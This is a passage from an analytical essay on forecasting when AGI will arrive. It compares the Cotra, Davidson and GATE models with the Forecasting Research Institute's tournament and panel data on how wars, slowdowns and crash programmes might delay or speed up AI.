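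Alexander concludes in his 2026 retrospective that Cotra's bet on smooth, measurable progress was mostly right. He finds only two sudden changes in the history of AI, a jump in the size of training runs around 2010 and a jump in the length of tasks that models could do around 2024. Both were accelerations, and he thinks the first was already included in Cotra's trends. However, the years since 2020 are a weak test of the argument about shocks, because they included a pandemic but no war between great powers.

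Cotra's largest error was in the trend for algorithmic progress, which she had warned she had spent the least time on. According to Alexander, it ran at about 200% a year instead of 30%. If algorithms improve threefold a year in the worked example, the date moves from 2044 to 2035, more than three times the shift caused by a state project that multiplies budgets by ten.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, had criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for the halving time of prices and for algorithmic progress. Cotra could have used a wide range of values for each to allow for both delaying and accelerating events without listing them, but then readers wouldn't have seen which events she had in mind.

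### Cotra's revisions and the tournament's inputs

In 2020, Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. Alexander guesses that her dates are now even earlier. Her ten-year revision is almost three times the largest delay from any shock in the worked example, so better estimates of the trends would have helped readers of the 2020 report more than a list of possible shocks.

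Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment, and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model but kept her distribution for the computation needed.

| Inputs | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
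| Cotra (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 3% | 20% | 61% |

Hadshar puts the resulting median at around 2080, but *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives around 2090. The later date fits better because the same calculation gives about a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which puts the median in the late 2080s.

The superforecasters differ from Cotra mostly because they expect the price of computation to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly after 2025. A blockade or a depression would change these same inputs. Some forecasters considered outside events when they estimated spending. One team mentioned a public project like the Manhattan Project and competition between the United States and China as reasons for higher spending, while another thought the days of "easy money" might be over. The superforecasters' inputs may therefore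 allow for events that Cotra's trends leave out, but a median of many forecasts doesn't show by how much.

The tournament's inputs also pushed back the forecast of a later model, which Epoch AI released in May 2023. It resembles Cotra's model but estimates the required computation from measurements of how AI models improve with scale, not from biology. Its default inputs gave a median of 2036. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' inputs moved this to 2065 and the experts' inputs to 2052, and that lower spending growth was the largest single cause of the delay. Epoch's range for that growth was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. The superforecasters made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and Alexander judges that Cotra's much faster path for spending was close to what happened.

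The superforecasters didn't accept the dates that these models gave when run with the superforecasters' own inputs. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model and 53% from Epoch AI's. The survey's demanding definition, a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year, may explain some of the gap. The superforecasters may also have doubted that enough computation would lead to transformative AI, or expected obstacles that neither model includes.

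## Speed-ups built into compute-based growth models

In Cotra's model, spending grows and algorithms improve along fixed trends, so better AI never speeds up work on later AI. Other modellers add this feedback by combining her idea that training AGI takes a certain amount of computation with economists' models of how research and investment drive growth. Progress in their forecasts then accelerates without any outside event.

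### The case for equations

If AI takes over a third of a chip designer's work, she can spend all her time on the other two thirds. This speeds up chip design no matter who owns the AI or why they bought it. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can do. A modeller can estimate the gain from past research spending and results, without guessing the chance of a government crash programme in 2031.

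Forecasters who list events can also count one cause several times. If AI becomes worth trillions of dollars a year, somebody will invest heavily, and it may make little difference to the date of AGI whether that is the US government, a chip company or a sovereign wealth fund. A forecaster who lists a state programme, an investment boom and a race between companies as separate accelerating events may be assigning three probabilities to the same rise in investment. Using one equation that ties spending to what AI can do avoids this repeated counting.

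This reasoning covers only events that AI's own progress causes, not a war over territory or a financial crash that starts in the housing market.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model repeats the same calculation for each step in time:

1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run from its budget, the price of computation and the quality of software, as Cotra does.
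2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In his best guess, 10³² operations with 2020's algorithms are enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.
3. Work out how much the automated tasks add to software research, chip research and GDP.
4. Raise software, hardware and spending accordingly, and start again.

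The acceleration comes from the effect of automation on research. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks. People can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work they do on each of those tasks. If AI keeps pace on its own half, research output doubles. In general, when AI does a share x of the tasks, output grows by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (1 − x)

AI can also do far more work on the tasks it takes over than people did, because developers can run many copies. The tasks that people still do limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, output can grow by at most the cube of the same factor.

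| Share of tasks that AI does | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The gains from automation are small at first and then climb steeply. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that, for software and chips, automation matters about as much as rising human investment once AI does around 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending, the threshold is about 45%. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher if he allowed for bottlenecks.

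In Tom Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI takes about 12 years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them if it contributes nothing to research or the economy, and about five years with automation. He also ran 10,000 simulations with varied parameters, and the median was about three years.

Davidson's model gives 2043 as the median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks. According to Davidson, Cotra's model gives 2053 with the same estimates of the computation required. When he compares single best guesses, he attributes about six years of acceleration to AI systems that speed up research and the economy before AGI arrives.

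### What happens when investors and governments notice

The closest thing to an accelerating event in Davidson's model is the "wake up" threshold, at which governments, militaries and large technology companies notice AI's value. AI crosses it when it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. World GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to workers, so those tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year.

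Investment then grows faster, as these doubling times show:

| What grows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money and labour for chip research | Doubles every 17 years | Doubles every 4 years |
| Money and labour for software research | Doubles every 3.5 years | Doubles every 2.8 years |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest training run | Constant after 2030 | Doubles about every year, up to a cap of about 10% |

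Davidson gives the last of these rates as a doubling in some places and a tripling in others. In his model, worldwide spending on computing power also doubles about every three years after wake up.

The extra chip research takes a long time to have much effect. Chips improve with the total of all past research, and it takes about eight years for that total's growth rate to rise from about 5% a year now to more than 10%. The larger training runs have an effect much sooner. If the largest run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year, that share grows tenfold in a little over three years. Davidson estimates that faster growth in training spending brings AGI forward by about two years compared with Cotra's model. In the worked example on Cotra's model, a state project that multiplied budgets by ten brought AGI forward by a similar amount, 2.6 years.

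He calls these growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Some of the data come from wars and a pandemic, which he uses as examples of how fast people can expand an industry or a field of research when they try. For chip production, he looked at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. For chip research, he looked at American defence research, which grew by 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and at the first half of 2020, when the number of papers on Covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold.

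Davidson worries that his approach is too cautious, because "wake up" only changes growth rates. He leaves out sudden jumps, such as a government tripling its chip research budget in one year. He also gives the example of a company buying most of a leading chip maker's output for a year and training a model with 100 times as much computation as any before it. A reader could well call this an accelerating event, but Davidson's growth model can represent it only as unusually fast growth.

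The model specifies the size and direction of wake up's effect on the headline date, but gives wake up no probability of its own. Davidson expects that in practice impressive demonstrations could set it off before AI has produced much value. He adds in a footnote that building larger models now might wake people up early and bring AGI forward by many years. The 6% threshold therefore stands in for an event whose timing is quite uncertain, and a forecaster who thought a military crisis might trigger it early would have to give that a probability separately.

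### Investment in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of the world economy with three connected parts:

- The AI development module turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute.
- The automation module turns effective compute into work. More of it widens the range of tasks that AI can do and increases the number of "digital workers" on each task.
- The economic module turns that work into output, part of which people reinvest in AI.

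Davidson chose the growth rates of investment himself. In GATE, investment is set by an imaginary planner who runs the whole economy and divides its output between consumption, AI and other capital to get the greatest value from consumption over time.

The planner invests more in AI as automation advances, because further automation becomes more valuable and the larger economy has more to invest. The extra cost of expanding chip production or other capital quickly holds investment back, as do the energy computing uses and the heat it gives off. Investment is also held back because the tasks AI can't yet do limit what it can add to output.

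Two optional settings can reduce investment further. The first assumes that some of the benefits of research go to people other than the investors, who therefore undervalue it and spend too little. In the second, the planner doesn't know how much computation automation will take and learns from what happens. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to lower investment.

The basic version of GATE has no equivalent of "wake up" because its planner has perfect foresight and already knows what AI will be worth. The closest equivalent is the uncertainty setting, in which good results can raise the planner's expectations and so increase investment. Bad results should lower investment, whereas in Davidson's model interest in AI never falls after "wake up".

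But a single planner can't go to war or enter an arms race, and an arms race is one of the main reasons a government might start a crash programme. Epoch AI chose this simplification to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how markets work, and it is reasonable for studying growth.

### Wars, laws and depressions

Davidson's equations connect software, chips, spending, automation and GDP. A war, a ban or a blockade could affect the model only by changing one of these. GDP in the model grows by about 3% a year before automation adds to it, so the model never produces a depression by itself. If a reader added one that cut GDP by 10%, spending on training would also fall by 10%. At the pace of his best-guess scenario without automation, developers would make up the loss in less than two months. A real depression would do more damage because investors would also cut the share of GDP they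 spend on AI. Davidson sets the growth of that share by assumption.

He acknowledges that his framework ignores the lag between developing AI and using it, and he calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". When he adjusted the results by judgement to reach his own view, he made the transition to full automation about 30% longer to allow for ordinary frictions, but he made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow AI down out of concern about catastrophic risks. He considers regulation mainly as an obstacle to selling AI, and expects it to matter less for AI research and chip production, which involve no customers. He mentions war in a note on measuring AI's effect on economic growth, where he would exclude growth from recovery after a war or disaster.

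Epoch AI's introduction to *GATE* lists mostly technical limitations. For example, the model leaves out the supply of training data and productivity growth unrelated to AI, and it treats the range of human tasks as fixed. The list doesn't include wars, depressions or limits on AI development. Epoch AI suggests that researchers could extend the model to study labour market regulation, taxes and subsidies.

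Readers can still simulate some outside events by changing a model's inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can do this with Davidson's model, which Epoch AI coded. GATE also has a public website.

| Event | Change in Davidson's model | Change in *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Early crash programme | Wake up at less than 6% of tasks | Planner undervalues research less |
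| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Slower growth in worldwide spending on chips | Higher cost of expanding chip production |
| Depression | Slower growth in all AI investment | More uncertainty about returns |
| Ban on large training runs | Lower cap on the largest run's share of computing power | No close match |

Changing an input is a rough substitute for modeling a war or a depression, because the change normally applies for the whole simulation, while these events begin and end. The ranges Davidson tested are also too narrow for the worst cases. He would be surprised if worldwide spending on chips grew by less than 10% a year after wake up, because that seems very low "for a world that's trying its best to expand chip production". But an attack that destroyed the leading chip factories could make spending shrink for years.

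His simulations assume that if investment grows slowly in one part of AI, it probably grows slowly in the others. Some of the 10,000 runs therefore look like a long slump, and others like a long boom. But he chose the ranges to reflect his uncertainty about how fast the industry can grow, so the share of runs that resemble a slump isn't an estimate of the probability of a slump.

Davidson also ranked the inputs by how much they affect the time between 20% and full automation. The computation required for AGI ranked first, and the top seven included neither the investment growth rates nor the threshold for wake up. This suggests that an outside event that changed spending would have a fairly small effect on that period. It may affect the date of AGI more, because wake up normally comes before the 20% point and the ranking leaves out any time gained or lost before then.

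### How strong the feedback is now

Davidson had to guess how much AI would help researchers, because AI did little research in 2023. Better evidence is now available. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if computing power and the number of researchers stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) explains that it wants to know whether to expect an acceleration because it uses forecasts of AI capabilities in its risk assessments.

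The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

The first number is about one. In recent years research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so researchers have had to triple their effort each time efficiency tripled to keep up the pace. For the third number, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if seven more points are enough to triple research effort, which means each point must increase it by about 15%.

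The second number, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%.

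Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

Still, the result depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If the higher estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls from 15% a point to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grows fivefold a year and efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to more than 22%.

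The feedback is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

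Other evidence suggests that the gains could run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to an orchard robot that might pick only the fruit that is easy to reach. The agents may likewise make the simple improvements to an algorithm and leave the difficult ones to people. More capable AI may also need more computing power for experiments than companies can supply.

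The acceleration could be limited to work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. AI might then improve quickly at programming and mathematics without getting much better at other things people do. This matters a lot for AGI forecasts, because most definitions of AGI require AI to match people at nearly everything.

In Davidson's model, automation can shorten the path to AGI even when its feedback loop can't sustain itself, because people also keep increasing their investment. His estimate of the return on software research, 1.25, is close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about one. But Davidson assumed much slower progress in algorithms, and he expected that a more optimistic assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

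In a second loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower. They also point out that most of AI companies' spending depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue, so a financial panic could interrupt the loop even if AI kept improving.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss political obstacles at the end of the paper, outside the equations. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They write that such barriers could stop an acceleration "in its tracks", but they don't estimate how likely this is or how large its effect would be.

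### Comparing built-in speed-ups with outside events

The models calculate the effect of automation in detail but leave out outside events such as a blockade. The six years that Davidson attributes to automation can't be compared directly with the expected effect of a blockade, which is weighted by its probability. For example, a 1.6-year delay with a 20% chance of happening comes to about four months on average. The six years come from a scenario that uses his best guess for every parameter, so they include no discount for the chance that the feedback is weaker. A forecaster who thinks automation is equally likely to save six years or two should count four. Davidson's simulations do allow for uncertainty about the feedback, but none of them includes a blockade.

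A forecaster who starts from Davidson's date of 2043 and adds a crash programme also risks counting the same speed-up twice. Davidson based the growth of investment after wake up partly on wartime production and postwar defence research, so his date already assumes a fairly rapid mobilization. A crash programme would bring AGI forward further only if it started before wake up or expanded investment faster than he assumes. Delays don't have this problem, because he used the growth in munitions output during the Second World War but not the destruction of factories. A forecaster can therefore push the date back for war damage without counting it twice.

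The feedback also changes how much an outside event matters. Suppose a blockade cuts effective compute to a quarter of what it would have been, and the speed of progress depends only on how much effective compute developers have. In Davidson's best guess, progress averages about a third of an order of magnitude a year without automation and 0.8 with it. Developers would then need about 1.8 years to recover if the blockade came before AI could help with research, but about nine months if it came when automation was well under way. A crash programme that quadrupled effective compute would gain the same amounts of time. A forecaster who gives either event a single size in years will therefore be wrong for at least one of these dates.

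## Delaying and accelerating factors in forecasters' written reasons

Forecasters who explain their AGI dates in writing can mention any event, whether or not a model has a variable for it. They can also write that a war might either delay AGI or bring it forward. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such explanations since 2022, first in a tournament and more recently from a standing panel of experts.

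### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Over four stages, participants worked in teams, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Each team wrote a rationale for each question, summarizing its members' arguments.

AGI forecasts for dates as distant as 2060 can't be checked for decades, so the institute scored them with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting what other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for good rationales. Despite these incentives, few participants changed their minds, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

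One question asked for the date of the first "advanced AI". As in the Metaculus question on AGI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test and do well on questions across many fields and on programming problems. It also had to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play, which replaced the Metaculus requirement to assemble a model car.

Another question asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament asked about AGI directly, and defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much as full replacement would.

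| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

These figures record opinion in 2022. Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last column is also weak evidence about AI experts in general, since only nine experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

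Tournament participants, like Metaculus forecasters, were predicting what would actually happen, so a good forecast had to allow for outside events. The participants' rationales show which events they had in mind.

### Outside factors in the published summary

Hadshar and the institute's staff published a summary of the teams' arguments about timelines. Most concern the technology, such as whether larger models will keep improving. Six fall under "external factors", and footnotes quote the teams that raised them. The summary quotes nine teams, numbered 336 to 344.

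| External factor | Effect on AGI | Teams quoted | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms races that follow wars | Sooner | 339 | War might speed up development |
| Wars | Later | 339 | War might halt progress |
| Intentional slowdowns | Later | 336, 344 | Legislation or a public backlash; deliberate limits on progress |
| Other catastrophes | Later | 338, 343, 344 | Human extinction, or a setback of years or decades |
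| Economic downturns | Later | 343 | Nothing about a downturn |
| Attacks on AI's vulnerabilities | Later | 341 | Poisoned training data, sabotage of server farms |

Entries describing delays outnumber those describing speed-ups five to one. Six of the nine teams mentioned a delay, and one mentioned a speed-up.

War is the only event listed as both a delaying and an accelerating factor. Both entries come from one sentence by Team 339, which said that wars might halt progress but that "this reasoning could also be used for accelerating development" because of arms races.

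The footnote on economic downturns does not support the entry. It quotes a sentence listing possible obstacles to AGI, "X-Risks, slow scientific progress, or the unknown theoretical impossibilities", which also appears in the footnote on catastrophes. The summarizers may have meant to quote a different team. In their companion summary, on the inputs to Cotra's model, Hadshar and the institute quote team 336's worry that a global economic decline could slow the fall in chip prices.

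None of the quotations about timelines mentions a pandemic. A severe one could count as a "non-AI catastrophe", which team 344 thought might set humanity back by years or decades, so it could only delay AGI. In the companion summary, team 336 thought Covid-19 had raised hardware and electricity prices, which would come down again. On this view, a pandemic causes a temporary delay. No quotation in either summary suggests that a pandemic might lead governments to mobilize.

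None of the six entries has a probability or a size, but some of the quotations include probabilities. Team 338 put the chance of human extinction at above 5% at long dates, and concluded that the high-end answer to the date question was "never". Team 337 noted that forecasters gave catastrophes a probability of around 5%, so they should affect only the 95th percentile of the chip price forecast, the figure forecasters thought prices had a 95% chance of staying below.

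The possibility of human extinction before AGI limits how high a forecaster's probability of AGI can go, but it has little effect on her median date. If she sees a 6% chance that humanity dies out before it builds AGI, her overall probability reaches 50% when her forecast assuming no extinction reaches 50 ÷ 0.94, or about 53%. If that forecast rises by two points a year, her median is later by only about a year and a half.

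Team 344's remark about catastrophe has the opposite problem, because it has no visible effect on the numbers. According to the footnote, the remark comes from an argument for a 55% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 and a 100% chance by 2050. Unless the 100% is rounded, whoever made that forecast gave no probability to a catastrophe they said could prevent AGI by 2050. The summary still lists the remark as a reason for longer timelines.

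### Forecasters or summarizers

The summarizers made the imbalance look somewhat larger than it was. Besides the entry on downturns, they included team 341's argument about attacks on AI, which came from its discussion of whether AI would cause a catastrophe, not of when AGI would arrive. Team 337's reasons for higher spending were a project like the Manhattan Project, whose chance it described as "not small", and rivalry between China and the United States. The summarizers put both reasons in the companion summary, so readers of the timelines summary see them only if they follow a link.

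Still, the summarizers don't seem to have favoured delays on purpose. They used team 339's sentence on both sides, though they could have listed it only under delays.

The two summaries together give a fairer count. Seven teams mentioned a war, catastrophe, slowdown, attack or economic decline that could delay AI. Only two, 337 and 339, mentioned a political event that could speed it up. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from the forecasters.

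This count leaves out sudden advances in computing hardware, such as quantum or optical computers, which four teams thought might speed up AI. The timelines summary lists these separately from external factors. It would be reasonable to count them as outside events, which would raise the number of teams that mentioned a speed-up to six. But then the unforeseen technical obstacles that several teams mentioned should also count, adding to the delays.

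The tournament's subject probably explains much of the forecasters' emphasis. Many of its questions were about catastrophes, and people who have spent months estimating the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics will easily think of them when asked what could stop AGI. Team 337 thought of a Manhattan Project when asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost, which a government could affect. If the tournament had asked what might make AGI arrive ten years earlier than expected, more teams might have mentioned state projects.

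Reciprocal scoring probably mattered less, because its effect is the same for delays and speed-ups. It gives a forecaster little reason to adjust her date for any event that she expects other participants to ignore.

### The institute's expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has surveyed a panel of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of participants' rationales to find the main reasons for fast and slow forecasts of AI progress. They also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Comparing the rationales of people who expect fast and slow progress can explain the disagreement, but those rationales may not explain why one person's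 range is wide. For example, a war that a forecaster thinks is possible but unlikely would affect their range more than their central date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI dates from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is much more demanding than the tournament's. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

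The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The well-known date of 2050 is the median year if that happens, so it is a conditional forecast. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional one:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

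The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the unconditional median in about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date. The result is approximate because it combines two medians that may come from different people.

The panel's condition is milder than the survey instruction to assume no major disruption. A war that delays AGI from 2045 to 2055 still counts towards the 2050 median. The condition excludes only scenarios in which a catastrophe, a permanent ban or the difficulty of the technology prevents AGI until after 2100. It doesn't exclude speed-ups such as a crash programme, because they bring AGI forward. The 2050 median therefore includes every speed-up that panelists allowed for but leaves out the longest delays.

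The same survey asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040. This is more even-handed than the tournament's approach because it prompts everyone to consider both directions before anyone summarizes the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't include those factors in the four results it highlights. It publishes its analysis of the rationales separately, on the panel's website.

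Other surveys of the panel asked for separate forecasts of several outside events. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. An earlier survey, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was about AI speeding up its own development. That speed-up would come from AI itself, but the survey also covered the construction of very large data centres, which could reflect an investment boom.

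A forecaster could take an event's probability from the answers on catastrophes or restrictions, but she would still need to estimate the event's effect on AGI. For a restriction, she could ask panelists for the chance of AGI by 2040 if a government restricts a model by 2030, and the chance if none does. The difference between the two might not reflect the restriction's effect, because governments are more likely to restrict very capable models. Panelists might therefore give AGI a higher chance if there is a restriction, even if they all thought the restriction itself would slow AI down.

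### Samotsvety's forecasts

Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. To count as AGI, a system had to pass a similar Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts. Like the tournament's dates, these forecasts should allow for outside events.

In 2024 seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of 16 kinds of calamity would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. They put war at 23%, a natural pandemic at 22%, something not on the list at 21%, biological weapons at 2.2% and a financial crisis at 0.59%.

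These estimates include probabilities, which the tournament's summary lacks, but they don't include the events' effects on AI. They also leave out accelerating events, which is reasonable because the group wanted to help an organisation that tries to prevent or limit catastrophes.

Forecasts of calamities that kill a million people are hard to use in an AGI timeline forecast, because the number of deaths is a poor guide to the effect on AI. A civil war in a country without a chip industry could kill a million people and barely affect AI research, while a blockade of Taiwan could kill very few and cut off most of the supply of advanced chips. One forecaster gave a 15% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan, and about a 40% chance that such a conflict would kill a million people in a year. Together these give a 6% chance of a calamity from such a conflict, but someone forecasting AGI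 needs the full 15%. The difference is even larger for financial crises. A forecaster put the chance of any financial crisis at 15%, about 25 times the group's figure for one that kills a million people.

One forecaster did connect war with AI, but in the opposite direction from the tournament teams. The forecaster gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, about a 40% chance within ten years. If it arrives, the chance of a major war would be perhaps 60%, because superintelligence would be destabilizing. If it doesn't, the chance would be about 25%. The overall chance of war is then

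0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.24 + 0.15 = 39%

which fits the highest of the group's individual estimates for war, 40%.

These figures also imply that superintelligence arrives in 62% (0.24 ÷ 0.39) of the futures with a major war and in 26% of the others. This difference doesn't show whether war would speed up AI, because in this forecaster's reasoning AI causes the war. A question about that effect has to specify that the war starts before superintelligence arrives.

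### Arguments for and against verbal reasons

The best argument for written reasons is that they can describe effects that other methods miss. Survey instructions exclude wars that do damage, and the growth models have no variable for war. Team 339 covered in one sentence how war could either delay or speed up AI. Written reasons can also raise events that questionnaire designers are unlikely to think of, such as cryptocurrency miners attacking AI systems to get more computing power. Team 341 suggested this possibility, along with attacks by criminals and hostile states, and said such attacks might slow or at times reverse the development of AGI.

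Written reasons also make it easier to find mistakes that a table of medians can hide. For example, according to the companion summary, team 337 noticed that five of the eight members who had forecast chip prices relied on faulty data, and concluded that the team's forecast was therefore faulty too.

But although readers can check the facts in a rationale, they usually can't check how much weight each reason had. Suppose three forecasters all accept team 339's sentence. Each gives AGI a 50% chance by 2043 without a war, and thinks a war is 20% likely. If the war mainly does damage, they expect the chance of AGI to fall to 20%. If it mainly sets off an arms race, they expect it to rise to 70%. They disagree only about how often a war would mainly do damage:

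| Chance that a war mainly does damage | Effect on the 50% forecast |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 points lower |
| 40% | None |
| 10% | 3 points higher |

Three forecasters could endorse the same rationale even if one thinks the risk of war makes AGI by 2043 less likely and another thinks it makes it more likely.

There is also evidence that people's words and numbers don't always match. In the survey after the tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, though the two deadlines are just two years apart. Some people may say they agree that something will happen when they think it is slightly less likely than not, or they may not have compared their answers. Either way, a reader can't infer a probability from a sentence such as "wars may slow down AI development".

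*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay, argues that models are better than verbal reasons because people can inspect the numbers, change them and see how the conclusion changes. It cites a later project in which the institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI. After 80 hours, the sceptical superforecasters had raised their probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.12%. The essay attributes this small change to the purely verbal arguments. It notes that the institute's 150-page report on the project refers to only one of the models the essay recommends, through a podcast interview with Davidson.

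One of the essay's examples comes from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who used past technologies to estimate how often progress suddenly jumps. He gave a 30% chance that AI is the kind of technology that will see a large jump and, if it is, about a 2% chance each year that the jump happens. Over 20 years, that comes to 0.3 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 10%. A reader who thinks the 30% should be 15% can halve the result. None of the tournament's entries gives a probability for an event that would speed up AI, as this estimate does.

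However, using models, as the essay recommends, wouldn't solve the problem for wars and laws. Davidson's model, which the essay praises, has no variable for either, so two people who disagree about a blockade of Taiwan could adjust every number in it without learning how much the blockade affects their forecasts. They would learn more from a list of reasons that at least names the blockade.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, a method that could combine the two approaches. Experts suggest events that would change their minds, and the institute turns these into precise questions. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it. The institute used the method for risks from advanced AI, but it would work equally well for timelines. Team 339's members, for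 example, would estimate the chance of a war, the chance that it sets off an arms race, and the chance of AGI by 2043 in each case. They could then calculate whether the risk of war raises or lowers their forecast.

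## The case for counting accelerating events as well

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they call transformative AGI. They multiplied ten probabilities. Five cover the technology and the factories, and multiply to about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding each kind of derailment, such as war or regulation, and multiply to about 38%, which lowers the result to about 0.4%. None of the ten covers an event that would bring AGI forward. Several people who commented on the paper online thought this omission made the result too low, and their arguments apply to any forecast that subtracts probability for derailments.

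### An event that can help or harm

One commenter thought that a conflict over Taiwan might raise the chance of transformative AGI. The calculation has a separate step for the damage from such a conflict, but any benefit has to be counted in other steps, such as the one on chips and power, and the commenter wasn't sure that it had been. A forecaster who always counts the damage but only sometimes counts the benefit will tend to underestimate the chance of transformative AGI.

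It is easy to miss the benefits of a disruptive event this way. Suppose a war leads the US government to pay for dozens of new chip factories. To count them, someone estimating future chip production would have to think of the war and add the extra factories, weighted by the war's probability. People who are thinking about factories probably won't do this, especially when they know that war comes up later in the list.

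The forecaster who lowered her chance of AGI by 2043 from 50% to 44% counted a disruption in the same one-sided way. She thought it was 20% likely and would cut the chance of AGI to 20%. Suppose that half of the possible disruptions instead raise the chance to 70%, like the arms race in the earlier example about war. Her forecast becomes

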